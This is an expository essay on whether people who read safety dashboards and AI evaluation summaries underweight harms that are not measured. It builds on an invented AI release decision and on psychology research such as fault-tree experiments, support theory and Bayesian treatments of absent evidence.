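# Whether decision-makers discount harms that safety dashboards and evaluation summaries do not measure

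## What safety summaries leave out and how a blank can be read

A safety summary is any dashboard, scorecard, table or report that condenses safety measurements for decision-makers. Examples include crash-test ratings for cars, hospital scorecards, and the tables of test results that AI companies publish with new models. Each covers the harms that someone chose to and could measure. An unmeasured harm is a possible harm for which the summary contains no measurement, and it may be as serious as any harm the summary covers.

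Do people who rely on safety summaries treat unmeasured harms as absent or minor when they have reason not to? Psychologists have studied similar questions since the 1970s, mostly using car faults, consumer products and job candidates. There is little direct evidence about readers of AI evaluations, so conclusions about them rest largely on inference from other fields.

### An invented release decision

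Suppose a manager must decide whether to release her company's AI assistant. The evaluators' one-page summary has two rows, one for help with cyberattacks and one for harmful medical advice, and both show low measured risk. It has no row for emotional dependence, where some users come to rely on the assistant in ways that damage the rest of their lives. The manager knows a little about this harm because the support team has forwarded her several worried messages from relatives of people who used the previous version.

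The missing third row is a gap, a place in a summary where a measurement of a relevant harm is missing. If the evaluators had printed "emotional dependence: not tested", it would be a flagged gap, meaning one that is marked in the summary. Every gap results from a selection rule, which is whatever determined which harms the evaluators measured and showed. They may have picked the most serious harms, the ones with a ready-made test, or the ones the company was happy to publish, and the manager may not know which.

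### Why the row is missing

A blank in a safety summary may mean that nobody thought of the harm. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives examples from expert risk assessment. Farmers and governments were using the insecticide DDT widely before scientists had considered the side effects that later damaged its reputation. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables controlling the separate safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Evaluators cannot name a harm they have not thought of, so they can only warn that their list is probably incomplete.

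A summary may also leave out a harm that the evaluators listed but never tested. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure in risk analysis, in which experts first list credible outcomes, including some that have never occurred, and then analyse the most important ones further. The evaluators know about the outcomes they listed but did not analyse further, and could flag each one in a single line.

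Less innocently, the evaluators may have run the test and left out the result. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studies the incentive to do this in a simple laboratory game, in which a sender holds private information and decides whether to disclose it to another player. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The game did not involve safety, but an evaluator whose employer wants to release the product faces a similar temptation.

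Finally, a row may contain a weak proxy, a number that tracks the harm only loosely. Wilson and colleagues discuss the "80% rule" for hiring tools, under which a tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. The threshold comes from legal precedent and tradition, and they point out that no empirical evidence shows it captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. When they re-analysed one language model's ranking of white and Black men's CVs, they found unfair outcomes in about 55% of scenarios under the 80% rule, but in about 21% under a threshold of two-thirds, which they derived from a test of statistical significance. A reader who sees only one of those figures sees a filled row, with no sign that another threshold would give a very different result. The reader would also usually not learn how much the results vary, since 21 of the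 28 sets of results that Wilson and colleagues reviewed consisted of single figures with no measure of spread. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to improve on this, and say that its usefulness to readers still needs testing. In the release example, a satisfaction score in a row headed "user wellbeing" would be a particularly weak proxy, since the most dependent users might well be the most satisfied.

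The manager cannot tell an unlisted harm, an untested harm and a withheld result apart, because all three leave the same blank on the page. Yet a withheld result is probably bad news, while a missing test may mean only that the test was expensive. The weak proxy is arguably the hardest problem to catch because it leaves no blank.

### Four readings of a blank

What a blank implies depends on what else the reader knows. *Approximating rationality under incomplete information* (Jekel, Glöckner and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two theft suspects, Hans and Bob. The thief may have dropped a pen at the scene. Hans's roommate is certain that Hans owns no such pen, and nobody knows whether Bob does. A police officer could ignore the pen, or reason that Bob probably doesn't own one either because such pens are rare. But if she has good grounds to think that the pen belonged to one of the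 two men, the same missing information would suggest that it was Bob's.

The manager has similar options. She can read the blank as zero, taking the missing row to mean that there is no problem. A manager who never notices the gap also treats the harm as zero, but without making that inference. The inference is somewhat reasonable, because people normally expect a speaker to mention whatever matters, and she may assume that the evaluators would have told her about a problem. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, consider this expectation as an explanation for their own results but doubt that it is the full explanation. In their bicycle experiment, readers with little or moderate knowledge tended to name the features they had just read about as the most important ones, while knowledgeable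 readers did not. If trust in the description's relevance fully explained this tendency, knowledgeable readers would probably have shown it too. The objection is reasonable, though only 18 of the 171 participants counted as highly knowledgeable.

She can also infer from the two low risks shown that the blank one is probably low too. Jekel and colleagues cite several studies in which people filled in missing facts from available ones, for instance by inferring high quality from a high price. The manager's inference is reliable only if the harms tend to occur together, and resistance to helping hackers is weak evidence about emotional dependence.

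A third option is to treat the blank as a reason for caution and rate the product somewhat lower. *More than Meets the Eye*, a study of television purchases, found that people rated a television less favourably the more information was missing about it. The paper contrasts this with earlier models in which people ignored missing attributes. In *Inference Effects without Inference Making?*, Simmons and Lynch (1991) used descriptions of competing brands to make readers think about attributes missing from the target products' descriptions. Readers then rated the target products lower, and the attributes they did see had less effect.

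The harshest way to read a blank is as the worst possible result, and a theoretical argument known as unravelling supports this reading. Suppose every company knows its own test result and can publish it truthfully at no cost. The company with the best result will publish. Buyers then know that any silent company has a worse result, so the company with the next-best result gains by publishing too, and so on until only the company with the worst result has a reason to stay silent. A fully rational reader therefore treats silence as the worst possible result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in the working-paper version of their study, note that the argument requires consumers to hold correct beliefs about undisclosed information. Many players in their game did not hold such beliefs and, without repeated feedback, trusted silence too much.

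Unravelling also requires a result to disclose. If the evaluators never listed emotional dependence, or had no time to test for it, their silence is not evidence of a bad result, unless they avoided the test because they expected one. People seem to be at least partly sensitive to distinctions like this. In the earlier research that Jekel and colleagues survey, people tended to assume the worst when the context suggested deliberate withholding, as in a job interview or an advertisement, and used other rules in other contexts.

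### What counts as discounting

Discounting here means giving an unmeasured harm less weight than the reader's own information justifies, not valuing the future below the present, as economists use the word. The manager gives emotional dependence a weight *w*, roughly how probable she thinks it is multiplied by how bad it would be. Her information supports a weight *w\**, which takes into account the relatives' messages, the existence of the gap and anything she knows about the selection rule. She discounts the harm when *w* < *w\**.

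Simple ignorance can lead to the same approval without any discounting. If no messages had reached her and she had never heard of emotional dependence, *w\** would itself be low. She should still give some weight to the fact that summaries are incomplete, but if the product later hurt people, her mistake would mostly be a lack of knowledge. She could also approve the product because she has good reason to think the harm is small. If she reads the messages, finds that they all concern a feature the engineers have since removed, and concludes that little risk remains, her *w* is low because *w\** is low.

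Neither an approved release nor a low estimate of the harm is therefore evidence of discounting. An outside observer rarely knows *w\** for a particular person, so experimenters compare groups. If they assign displays to readers at random, the groups should have the same background knowledge on average, and a systematic difference between them must come from the display.

### Notice, weigh, decide

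According to the claim that gaps in safety summaries distort decisions, a reader either misses a gap or notices it but gives it too little weight, and the resulting error changes her decision. Evidence for one of these three steps is not evidence for the other two.

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which readers with low or moderate knowledge of cameras rated a camera about as favourably, and as confidently, after seeing a few good attributes as after seeing many. Readers moderated their evaluations of the thinly described camera only when something made them aware that important information was missing. Psychologists call the failure to notice missing relevant information, or to adjust for it, omission neglect. According to *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should*, which reports a series of experiments on deliberate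 nondisclosure, people may overlook the omission altogether, or they may see it and still fail to draw the right inference. A "not tested" row would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

The stock-picking experiments of Jekel and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Participants weighed missing information well, but the experiments didn't test whether they would notice it was missing, because a question mark marked each gap. In the first experiment, 60 participants chose the more profitable of two stocks from the recommendations of four experts, with one recommendation missing in every trial. They also saw how often each expert gave positive recommendations and how often each expert's verdicts on the two stocks differed, and they were good at inferring the missing value from these rates. Few safety summaries come with statistics on what their blanks usually contain.

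Misjudging a harm does not always lead to a wrong decision. Our manager could badly underrate emotional dependence and still decide correctly, either because giving the harm its proper weight would not have changed her decision or because she refuses the release on other grounds. Similarly, a participant who moves a rating by one point on a nine-point scale has changed a judgement, but only experiments that make people choose can show whether she would have approved a different product.

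### Two experimental designs

One way to test the claim is to remove an item from a display and measure how people reassign its weight. One group sees a list of three causes of a problem plus a catch-all category, "all other problems", and divides 100 points among the four lines. On average, they give *a*, *b* and *c* points to the listed causes and *d* to the catch-all. A second group sees the same list without the third cause. That cause now falls under the catch-all, which should therefore receive *c* + *d*. If it receives less, people have given the third cause less weight because it was not listed. Slovic and colleagues describe the best-known use of this design, which concerned the reasons a car fails to start.

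Sanbonmatsu and colleagues extended it from lists of causes to an overall judgement. Ninety-eight business students read about a car with three attractive features, then divided 100% of importance among features of cars in general. One group's list had nine features and a line for all others. The other group's list had only the three described features and the same final line. Students with the short list gave those three features 80.8% of the importance, compared with 34.7% from students with the long list, and then rated the car more favourably.

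Such results show that the two groups disagree, but not which group is closer to the truth. The short list may have made readers neglect six features, or the long list may have made them overestimate these. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an improbable hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem riskier. We can therefore call the gap between the groups discounting only if we assume that the fuller display leads to more accurate judgements, or if we can check the judgements against an independent standard such as real frequencies.

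The other design keeps every fact the same and changes only whether it appears as a number. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people to choose between two conference sites, one better connected and the other more sustainable. Half saw connectedness as a score out of five and sustainability in words, and the other half saw the reverse. While choosing, everyone could see a key in which "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. People chose the better-connected site 78.0% of the time when connectedness was a number and 60.8% of the time when it was a word. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation, the tendency to favour the option that is better on whichever attribute appears as a number. Another experiment added groups who saw both attributes as numbers or both as words, which gives a baseline for how far a mixed display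 shifts people from their ordinary preferences.

This comparison depends on participants reading the words and pictures as equal to the matching numbers, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not always do so exactly. The mismatches were small and ran in different directions across experiments, so they are unlikely to explain a consistent shift towards the number. The experiments measure real choices between options, so they test the decision itself, which ratings do not. They cannot test whether people notice missing information, because none is missing. The findings fit a manager who reads "emotional dependence: moderate concern" beside two percentages, but a manager whose dashboard has no third row is closer to the readers of the shortened lists.

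## When it is reasonable to give an unmeasured harm little weight

The manager is discounting emotional dependence only if it deserves more weight than the manager gives it, and sometimes a harm's absence from a dashboard or summary justifies giving it almost no weight. Similarly, a traveller who finds no mention of Hatfield in the timetable for the London to Newcastle train can reasonably conclude from that alone that the train doesn't stop there.

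Logic textbooks have long warned against this kind of reasoning, which they call the argument from ignorance. It concludes that something must be false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. The stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, contrasted it with an argument that most people find acceptable, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, attributed the weakness to the examples' content, not their form.

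The drug argument is better because testing would probably have detected toxicity if the drug were toxic. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as safe, and a test clears 95% of safe drugs. If the test also catches 90% of toxic ones, a clean result raises the chance that the drug is safe from 50% to about 90%. If it catches 10% of them, a clean result raises that chance to only about 51%.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that looking for evidence of something and finding none makes the thing less likely, as long as the evidence would be more likely to turn up if the thing existed. If bears tend to leave tracks, finding none in the snow around a cabin makes a recent visit from a bear less likely. But the lack of tracks is not evidence either way if a friend staying in the cabin always covers them up, or if nobody went outside to look. Stephens therefore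 accepts the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" for a drug whose side effects nobody has looked for.

The manager's two low figures come from a search of this kind, but the missing row does not. A blank can still be informative, because somebody chose what to report. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) treats silence as a third message alongside good news and bad news. Its example is James, who is applying to study maths. If his maths teacher writes only that he is punctual and polite, the reader will suspect that he is bad at maths, since a teacher who thought him good would have said so. The reader would learn nothing about his maths from the same letter by a tutor who hardly knows him, because that tutor would not have mentioned it either way.

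### What the selection rule does to a blank

For a safety summary, the question is how probable a blank would be if the harm were serious, and how probable if it were minor. Bayes' rule combines the answers with what the manager believed beforehand:

odds of "serious" after the blank = odds of "serious" before × (chance of a blank if serious ÷ chance of a blank if minor)

The fraction in brackets depends entirely on the selection rule, so two summaries that look identical can justify different conclusions if their evaluators used different rules to choose the rows.

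After reading the relatives' messages, the manager might put the chance that emotional dependence is serious at 10%. Among 1,000 harms like it, 100 would be serious and 900 minor. If evaluators measure 80% of the serious harms and 30% of the minor ones, they leave 20 serious and 630 minor harms unmeasured. Only 20 of those 650 harms are serious, so the lack of a measurement lowers the chance from 10% to about 3.1%. If evaluators are equally likely to measure serious and minor harms, the chance stays at 10%.

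Serious harms may be harder to measure than minor ones. A short questionnaire might pick up mild overuse of an assistant, while severe dependence could take months to develop. If evaluators measure 20 of 100 serious harms and 450 of 900 minor ones, 80 of the 530 unmeasured harms are serious. An unmeasured harm then has about a 15.1% chance of being serious, compared with 10% for harms overall.

The manager also needs to know the stakes before deciding. The two measured harms amount to 3 units in expectation. Emotional dependence would add 40 units of harm if serious and, for simplicity, none if minor. She refuses any release with total expected harm above 5 units.

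| Selection rule | Chance of serious harm after the blank | Expected cost of the unmeasured harm | Total | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators favour serious harms | 3.1% | 1.2 | 4.2 | Release |
| Seriousness makes no difference | 10% | 4.0 | 7.0 | Refuse |
| Serious harms are harder to measure | 15.1% | 6.0 | 9.0 | Refuse |

A manager who treats the blank as zero sees a total of 3 and releases the product every time. That decision is right only when the evaluators prioritise serious harms. Even then, she discounts the harm by 1.2 units, although this does not change her decision.

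She has 2 units to spare, so she should refuse if the chance of serious harm exceeds 5%. If the chance starts at 10%, a blank lowers it below 5% only if blanks are less than about half as likely for a serious harm as for a minor one. The starting figure also matters. If the relatives' messages had persuaded her that the chance was 20%, a blank from evaluators who favour measuring serious harms would have lowered it only to 6.7%. The total would then have been about 5.7, and she should have refused.

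Readers can also be too suspicious of a blank row. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, takes an example from a book by Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Presumably an act of sabotage would have alarmed him too. But if sabotage would be evidence of a plot, its absence must be at least slight evidence against one. Treating a blank row as bad news doesn't have to involve this contradiction, because the evaluators might have measured the harm and found it minor, which would have been good news.

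### Readers who know the rule

Several experiments suggest that people can reason this way, at least roughly, when they know how someone selected the information, so this standard does not seem unfairly demanding.

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, showed students 20 small birds from an imaginary island, all with "plaxium blood". They told one group that scientists had only had time to sample small birds, and the other that scientists had sampled only animals that had tested positive for plaxium. For the second group, the lack of other animals was informative, because a large bird with plaxium blood could have appeared in the sample and none did. Those students were less willing to assume that other animals had plaxium blood, and the same difference appeared in all four of the paper's experiments. Similarly, in Hsu and Griffiths (2016),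 adults learning an artificial language either treated a missing construction as ungrammatical or ignored its absence, depending on how the experimenters presented the task.

Harris and colleagues tested their theory on 95 students, who rated James's suitability for a maths degree from 0 to 100. Ratings fell when his maths teacher said only that he was punctual and well dressed, but the same remark from the tutor had no reliable effect. When the teacher's remark followed a glowing account of his ability, it raised the ratings. The students also estimated how likely each referee was to keep quiet about a good or a bad mathematician. Ratings predicted from those estimates using Bayes' rule correlated with the students' actual ratings at 0.43. This leaves most of the variation between individuals unexplained, although Harris and colleagues call the correlation strong.

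In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), 325 participants read about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The study varied whether the politician was the finance minister or a junior member of parliament, which answer the politician would have liked to give, and whether lying was illegal in the setting. A model using a separate group's prior beliefs accounted for about 98% of the variation across the eight average judgements. As the model predicted, people drew stronger conclusions from the minister's silence, since the junior politician might not have known the answer.

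The absence of a reported harm is also better evidence of safety when the record is more complete. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic organiser who is asked whether Smith is coming and replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This is a good reason to expect Smith if everyone else has answered the invitation, but a poor one if nobody has. In their experiment with 72 students, the strength of such arguments varied between library catalogues, hospital notes, newspaper archives and train timetables. A safety summary with a fixed list of required tests is more like a timetable, while one whose contents the company chose is more like a newspaper archive.

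These findings show that people can respond sensibly to a silence once they have the relevant background. In most of these experiments, the researchers either described the selection process or drew attention to the silence. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) suggests why this matters. It predicted that unexpected absences would be more noticeable, and people's judgements in its two experiments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model. A manager who doesn't expect a dashboard to have a row on emotional dependence has little reason to notice that it is missing.

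### Readers who do not know the rule

The manager probably doesn't know how the evaluators chose their rows. Leaving the chance at 10% treats the blank as carrying no information. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* examines when it is safe to ignore the selection process like this. A given message must be equally probable under every state of the world compatible with it, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. Here, a blank must be as likely for a serious harm as for a minor one. The paper shows that the condition holds rather infrequently. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) explains that it holds automatically only when the possible messages don't overlap. A blank is compatible with both a serious and a minor harm, so it overlaps with the messages that would have named either one.

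People can sometimes decide well without knowing the rule that determines what they are shown. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is hidden behind one of three doors and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 3, he had to open door 2, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3. De Cooman and Zaffalon (2014), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, work through his possible habits. If he always opens door 3 when he has the choice, the car must now be behind door 3. If he always opens door 2, the car is equally likely to be behind doors 1 and 3. The chance that switching wins is therefore between 50% and 100%, so switching is at least as good as staying, whatever the host's habit.

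If the manager knows nothing about the selection rule, the chance of serious harm could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the total anything from 3 to 43. Under De Cooman and Zaffalon's method, she would suspend judgement. They give a medical example in which a patient smokes and has an abnormal X-ray, but other test results are missing. Ordinary updating gives lung cancer a probability of about 65%. Their method is instead applied to every possible set of missing results. With one set, the patient is nine times as likely to be free of cancer as to have it, and with another, about 15 times as likely to have it, so the method returns both diagnoses. This accurately reflects the uncertainty but gives little help to someone who has to decide by a deadline.

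*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) offers a less pessimistic version, which separates information known to be missing at random from information missing for unknown reasons. If the manager learned that the evaluators had picked at random which harms to cover in their last few tests, she could leave the chance at 10% for any harm that was not picked and keep the wide range for the other unmeasured harms.

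She could also assign probabilities to the rules. Suppose she thinks the evaluators are as likely to prioritise serious harms as to find them harder to measure. With the percentages given earlier, the chance of serious harm is then about 8.5% and the total is about 6.4, so she should refuse. De Cooman and Zaffalon would object that even odds are arbitrary if she chooses them because she lacks information. That objection is fair, so she should ask the evaluators how they chose the rows, since their answer could reverse the decision.

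We can still sometimes say that the decision-maker has discounted the harm. Under the three rules in the table, the weight of the unmeasured harm should be between 1.2 and 6.0 units. If she doesn't know which rule applies, she can reasonably choose any weight in that range, but not zero. Zero would be right only if the evaluators never left a serious harm unmeasured.

### Harms without a probability

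The calculation cannot be done for a harm that nobody has thought of. The evaluators would have left it blank however serious it was, so the blank is no evidence about it. The manager cannot give it a starting probability either. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that a probability always refers to a specified event or type of event, so knowing the probability of one failure does not give an overview of everything that could go wrong.

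She might estimate how often similar products have caused serious harms that nobody had listed. If this has happened in one release out of 50, she has some reason to set aside 2%, or 0.8 units, for surprises. If the company already allowed for this when it set its limit of 5, she should not count it again. If this assistant differs a lot from earlier ones, she has reason to add more, because the past record would be a poor guide. She would be discounting unlisted harms if she left out this allowance, but not if she only failed to foresee the particular harm.

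In other cases, people can identify the harm but cannot estimate its probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that this is more common than it looks, because experts who supply exact figures have been wrong before and a rational decision-maker should allow for that. The manager's "10%" might well be a guess, but she only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 5%. Several worried families might be enough to settle that. If she cannot tell, we cannot call either decision an error by this standard.

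### The objection from endless imaginable harms

If unmeasured harms deserve weight, a critic may ask how many of them a manager must consider. The assistant might weaken people's memories, ruin a generation's handwriting or start a religious movement. No summary will cover every harm people can imagine, and a manager who took them all seriously would never release anything.

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an essay about nanotechnology, calls reasoning from what might conceivably happen a "mere possibility argument". Opponents of nanotechnology say it could lead to disaster, and enthusiasts say we must develop it because it could solve many of humanity's problems. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) makes a related objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle, under which regulators should restrict an activity even without evidence that significant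 harm is likely. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so in his view the principle forbids them all and "leads in no direction at all".

Giving a harm some weight does not mean letting it veto a decision. A harm with a one in 10,000 chance of costing 40 units adds 0.004 to the manager's total. This doesn't fully answer the critic, because just over 500 such harms would still push the total above 5, and an imaginative colleague could probably list that many in a week. But listing harms doesn't make them more likely. If experience suggests a 1% chance that something unforeseen goes seriously wrong, the probabilities of all the harms on the list must add up to roughly 1%, so together they contribute about 0.4 units, however long the list is.

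Sunstein's complaint applies to a rule that counts the harms on only one side of the decision. Refusing the release also does unmeasured harm, perhaps to lonely people whom the assistant would have helped, and the manager should weigh that harm in the same way.

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, proposes a procedure for sorting mere possibilities. The first step is to look for possibilities that point in different directions, and the next is to check them scientifically, which may refute some or make them more specific. Two symmetry tests then help identify arguments that an equally good argument on the other side would cancel. For example, the assistant might provoke a violent act by some unknown route, but it might just as well prevent one. Emotional dependence is harder to cancel out, because the relatives' messages describe things that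 have already happened to users. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* likewise argues that science and careful analysis can defeat many speculative claims, and warns that they can distract from more urgent problems.

The objection still has some force when the imagined loss is enormous. A one in 10,000 chance of losing a million units adds 100 to the total and outweighs everything the evaluators measured, even though the probability may be little more than a guess. Hansson's procedure gives more weight to possibilities that involve something new, have no limit in space or time, or interfere with complex systems. Its last step is to look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect. The procedure requires a good deal of judgement, so two careful managers could follow it and disagree.

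## Missing causes and the "all other problems" category

Suppose the manager's summary had a third line, "all other harms", and she had to estimate its share of the total risk. That line would include emotional dependence and anything else the evaluators left out. Researchers have given people similar tasks since the 1970s, and people usually assign too little to the catch-all category.

### A car that will not start

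Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system might fail. A fault tree links a failure, such as radioactive material escaping from waste buried in a salt deposit, to the events that could lead to it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that won't start and varied its layout to see how people's judgements changed.

Slovic and colleagues report in their later review that 93 college students saw the full tree, which had branches for the battery, starting, fuel and ignition systems, other engine problems, and mischief. Another 29 saw a tree with only the battery, fuel and engine branches, and 26 saw one with only the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Every tree also had an "all other problems" category.

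The students thought about 100 trips that a starting failure had delayed by at least a minute, and estimated how many of the delays each category had caused. They all read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Students with the short trees therefore had reason to think their list was incomplete, but they didn't know the researchers had cut half of the branches.

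Students with the full tree attributed an average of 19.5 failures to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "all other problems". Students who saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.0. Students who saw only the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have attributed 61.1 to it, but they attributed 22.7. Both groups assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4 to 43.2.

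### How much reaches the catch-all

The transferred share puts these results on a common scale. It is the part of the probability of the removed causes that readers move to the catch-all category:

transferred share = (catch-all on the short tree − catch-all on the full tree) ÷ (total for the removed causes on the full tree)

For students who saw the battery, fuel and engine branches, this is (14.0 − 7.8) ÷ 39.0, or about 16%. Full correction would be 100%. The table also includes professional car mechanics, who did the same task.

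| Readers and the branches they saw | Full-tree group / short-tree group | Catch-all on short tree | Full correction | Transferred share | Share if readers forgot the removed causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 93 / 29 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 16% | 13% |
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 93 / 26 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 28% | 17% |
| Mechanics: battery, fuel, engine | 13 / 16 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 41% | 10% |

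The last column is above zero because the estimates have to add up to 100. If students completely forgot the removed causes, every remaining category, including "all other problems," would grow in proportion. Students who forgot starting, ignition and mischief, but otherwise agreed with the full-tree group, would have attributed 43.2 failures to the battery, 31.6 to fuel, 12.4 to the engine and 12.8 to all other problems. The actual averages were 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0, so these students answered almost exactly as if the missing branches did not exist.

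The students whose tree had no battery or fuel branch did somewhat better, perhaps because a flat battery is such an obvious reason for a car not to start that some noticed it was missing.

These calculations treat the full-tree answers as correct, although they are only students' opinions. The mechanics' answers provide a partial check. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 44.1 failures to the causes missing from one short tree and 61.7 to those missing from the other, close to the 46.8 and 61.1 given by students who saw the full tree. Judged against the mechanics, the students with short trees put far too little in the catch-all. But on the battery, students with a short tree were closer to the mechanics than students with the full tree were. Mechanics with the full tree blamed it for 41.0 failures, compared with 43.2 for students with a short tree and 26.4 for students with the full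 one.

Asking people to divide 100 failures among causes shows how they rank those causes, but the manager has to judge how much harm there is in total. Another study by the same researchers replicated the original findings and also found that people who saw a short tree judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A summary with missing rows could therefore make the whole product seem safer and the measured harms seem like a larger part of the problem.

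### Why people leave the last line too low

The most natural explanation is that people don't think of the missing causes. Slovic and colleagues describe a mental shortcut called availability, in which people judge an event likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it. The phrase "all other problems" doesn't bring specific faults to mind the way "ignition system" does.

If readers have to fill in the last line from memory, their answers also depend on which harms they have heard about. Slovic and colleagues report a comparison of two American newspapers with national death statistics. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. People's estimates of how often each cause kills were strongly correlated with the number of deaths the newspapers had reported, even after the researchers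 controlled for the true frequencies. Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also follow their readers' interests, so the correlation doesn't prove that coverage distorts judgement. In the release example, the relatives' messages make emotional dependence easier to remember than an equally serious harm that nobody has complained about.

Another explanation is that some causes fit under more than one heading. A driver could classify a corroded battery cable as a problem with the battery or with the starting system. If the tree has no starting branch, the cable will probably go under "battery", and the catch-all will receive less even though the reader has forgotten nothing. Similarly, the manager might assume the row on harmful medical advice covers people who use the assistant in place of a therapist. Where this happens, a low transferred share overstates how much people neglect.

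Finally, readers may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. They isolated availability by observing which causes people could generate, assessed ambiguity by observing how people sorted causes into categories, and varied the credibility of the tree's cover story. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to the validity of such estimates, and that ambiguity worsened the problem wherever a tree's designers could not eliminate it. People had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should look like, but these expectations accounted for none of the shortfall in the catch-all category.

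This result matters because trust is the most charitable explanation. If readers had given the catch-all category low estimates because they trusted a competent author, they might not have been discounting the missing causes. But a cover story in an experiment is a fairly weak test of trust. A manager who has worked with the same evaluators for years may rely on their choice of rows much more than a participant relies on an unknown author's.

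*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, a later paper, suggests instead that people begin by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. Each category would start at about 14% if there were seven and at 25% if there were four. This would explain Fischhoff and colleagues' finding that people consider a branch more important when it is presented as two. An evaluator could make cyberattacks look like a larger part of the risk by listing them in two rows instead of one.

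According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully explain why estimates depend on how a list divides up the possibilities. But a pull towards equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment either. If every student had divided the 100 failures equally, the three removed branches and the catch-all would have received about 57 in total on the full tree, and the catch-all would have received 25 on a short one, a difference of 32. The actual differences were 33 and 38, even though the students clearly weren't dividing the failures equally. Forgetting probably causes most of the error, with the number of categories adding to it.

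### Judging a category whole or in parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). Its central claim is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. When people compare a description *A* with an alternative *B*, the theory gives the judged probability of *A* as

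P(*A* rather than *B*) = s(*A*) ÷ [s(*A*) + s(*B*)]

where s stands for support. The theory also assumes that "unpacking" a category, which means replacing it with a list of its parts, never reduces its support and often increases it. The list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent.

Suppose the manager gives the harms listed in their own rows a total support of 6 and "all other harms" a support of 2. She will judge that a future problem has a 25% chance (2 ÷ 8) of being one of the others. If the summary replaced "all other harms" with "emotional dependence", "bad financial advice" and "any remaining harms", she might give them supports of 2, 1.5 and 1. The same set of harms would then get about 43% (4.5 ÷ 10.5), although she has learned nothing about how common they are.

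*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. Fifty-nine physicians at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain and assigned probabilities to possible diagnoses. Half had a short list of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two types of infection. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Physicians with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

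The doctors may have assumed that anyone who mentions a diagnosis probably considers it a serious possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation. In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The four averages should have added to 100%, but they came to 164%. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take being asked about one outcome as a hint that it was likely.

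Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people overestimate the probability of whatever they are asked about. They gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The excess over 100% disappeared when there were only two possibilities, where naming one makes the other obvious.

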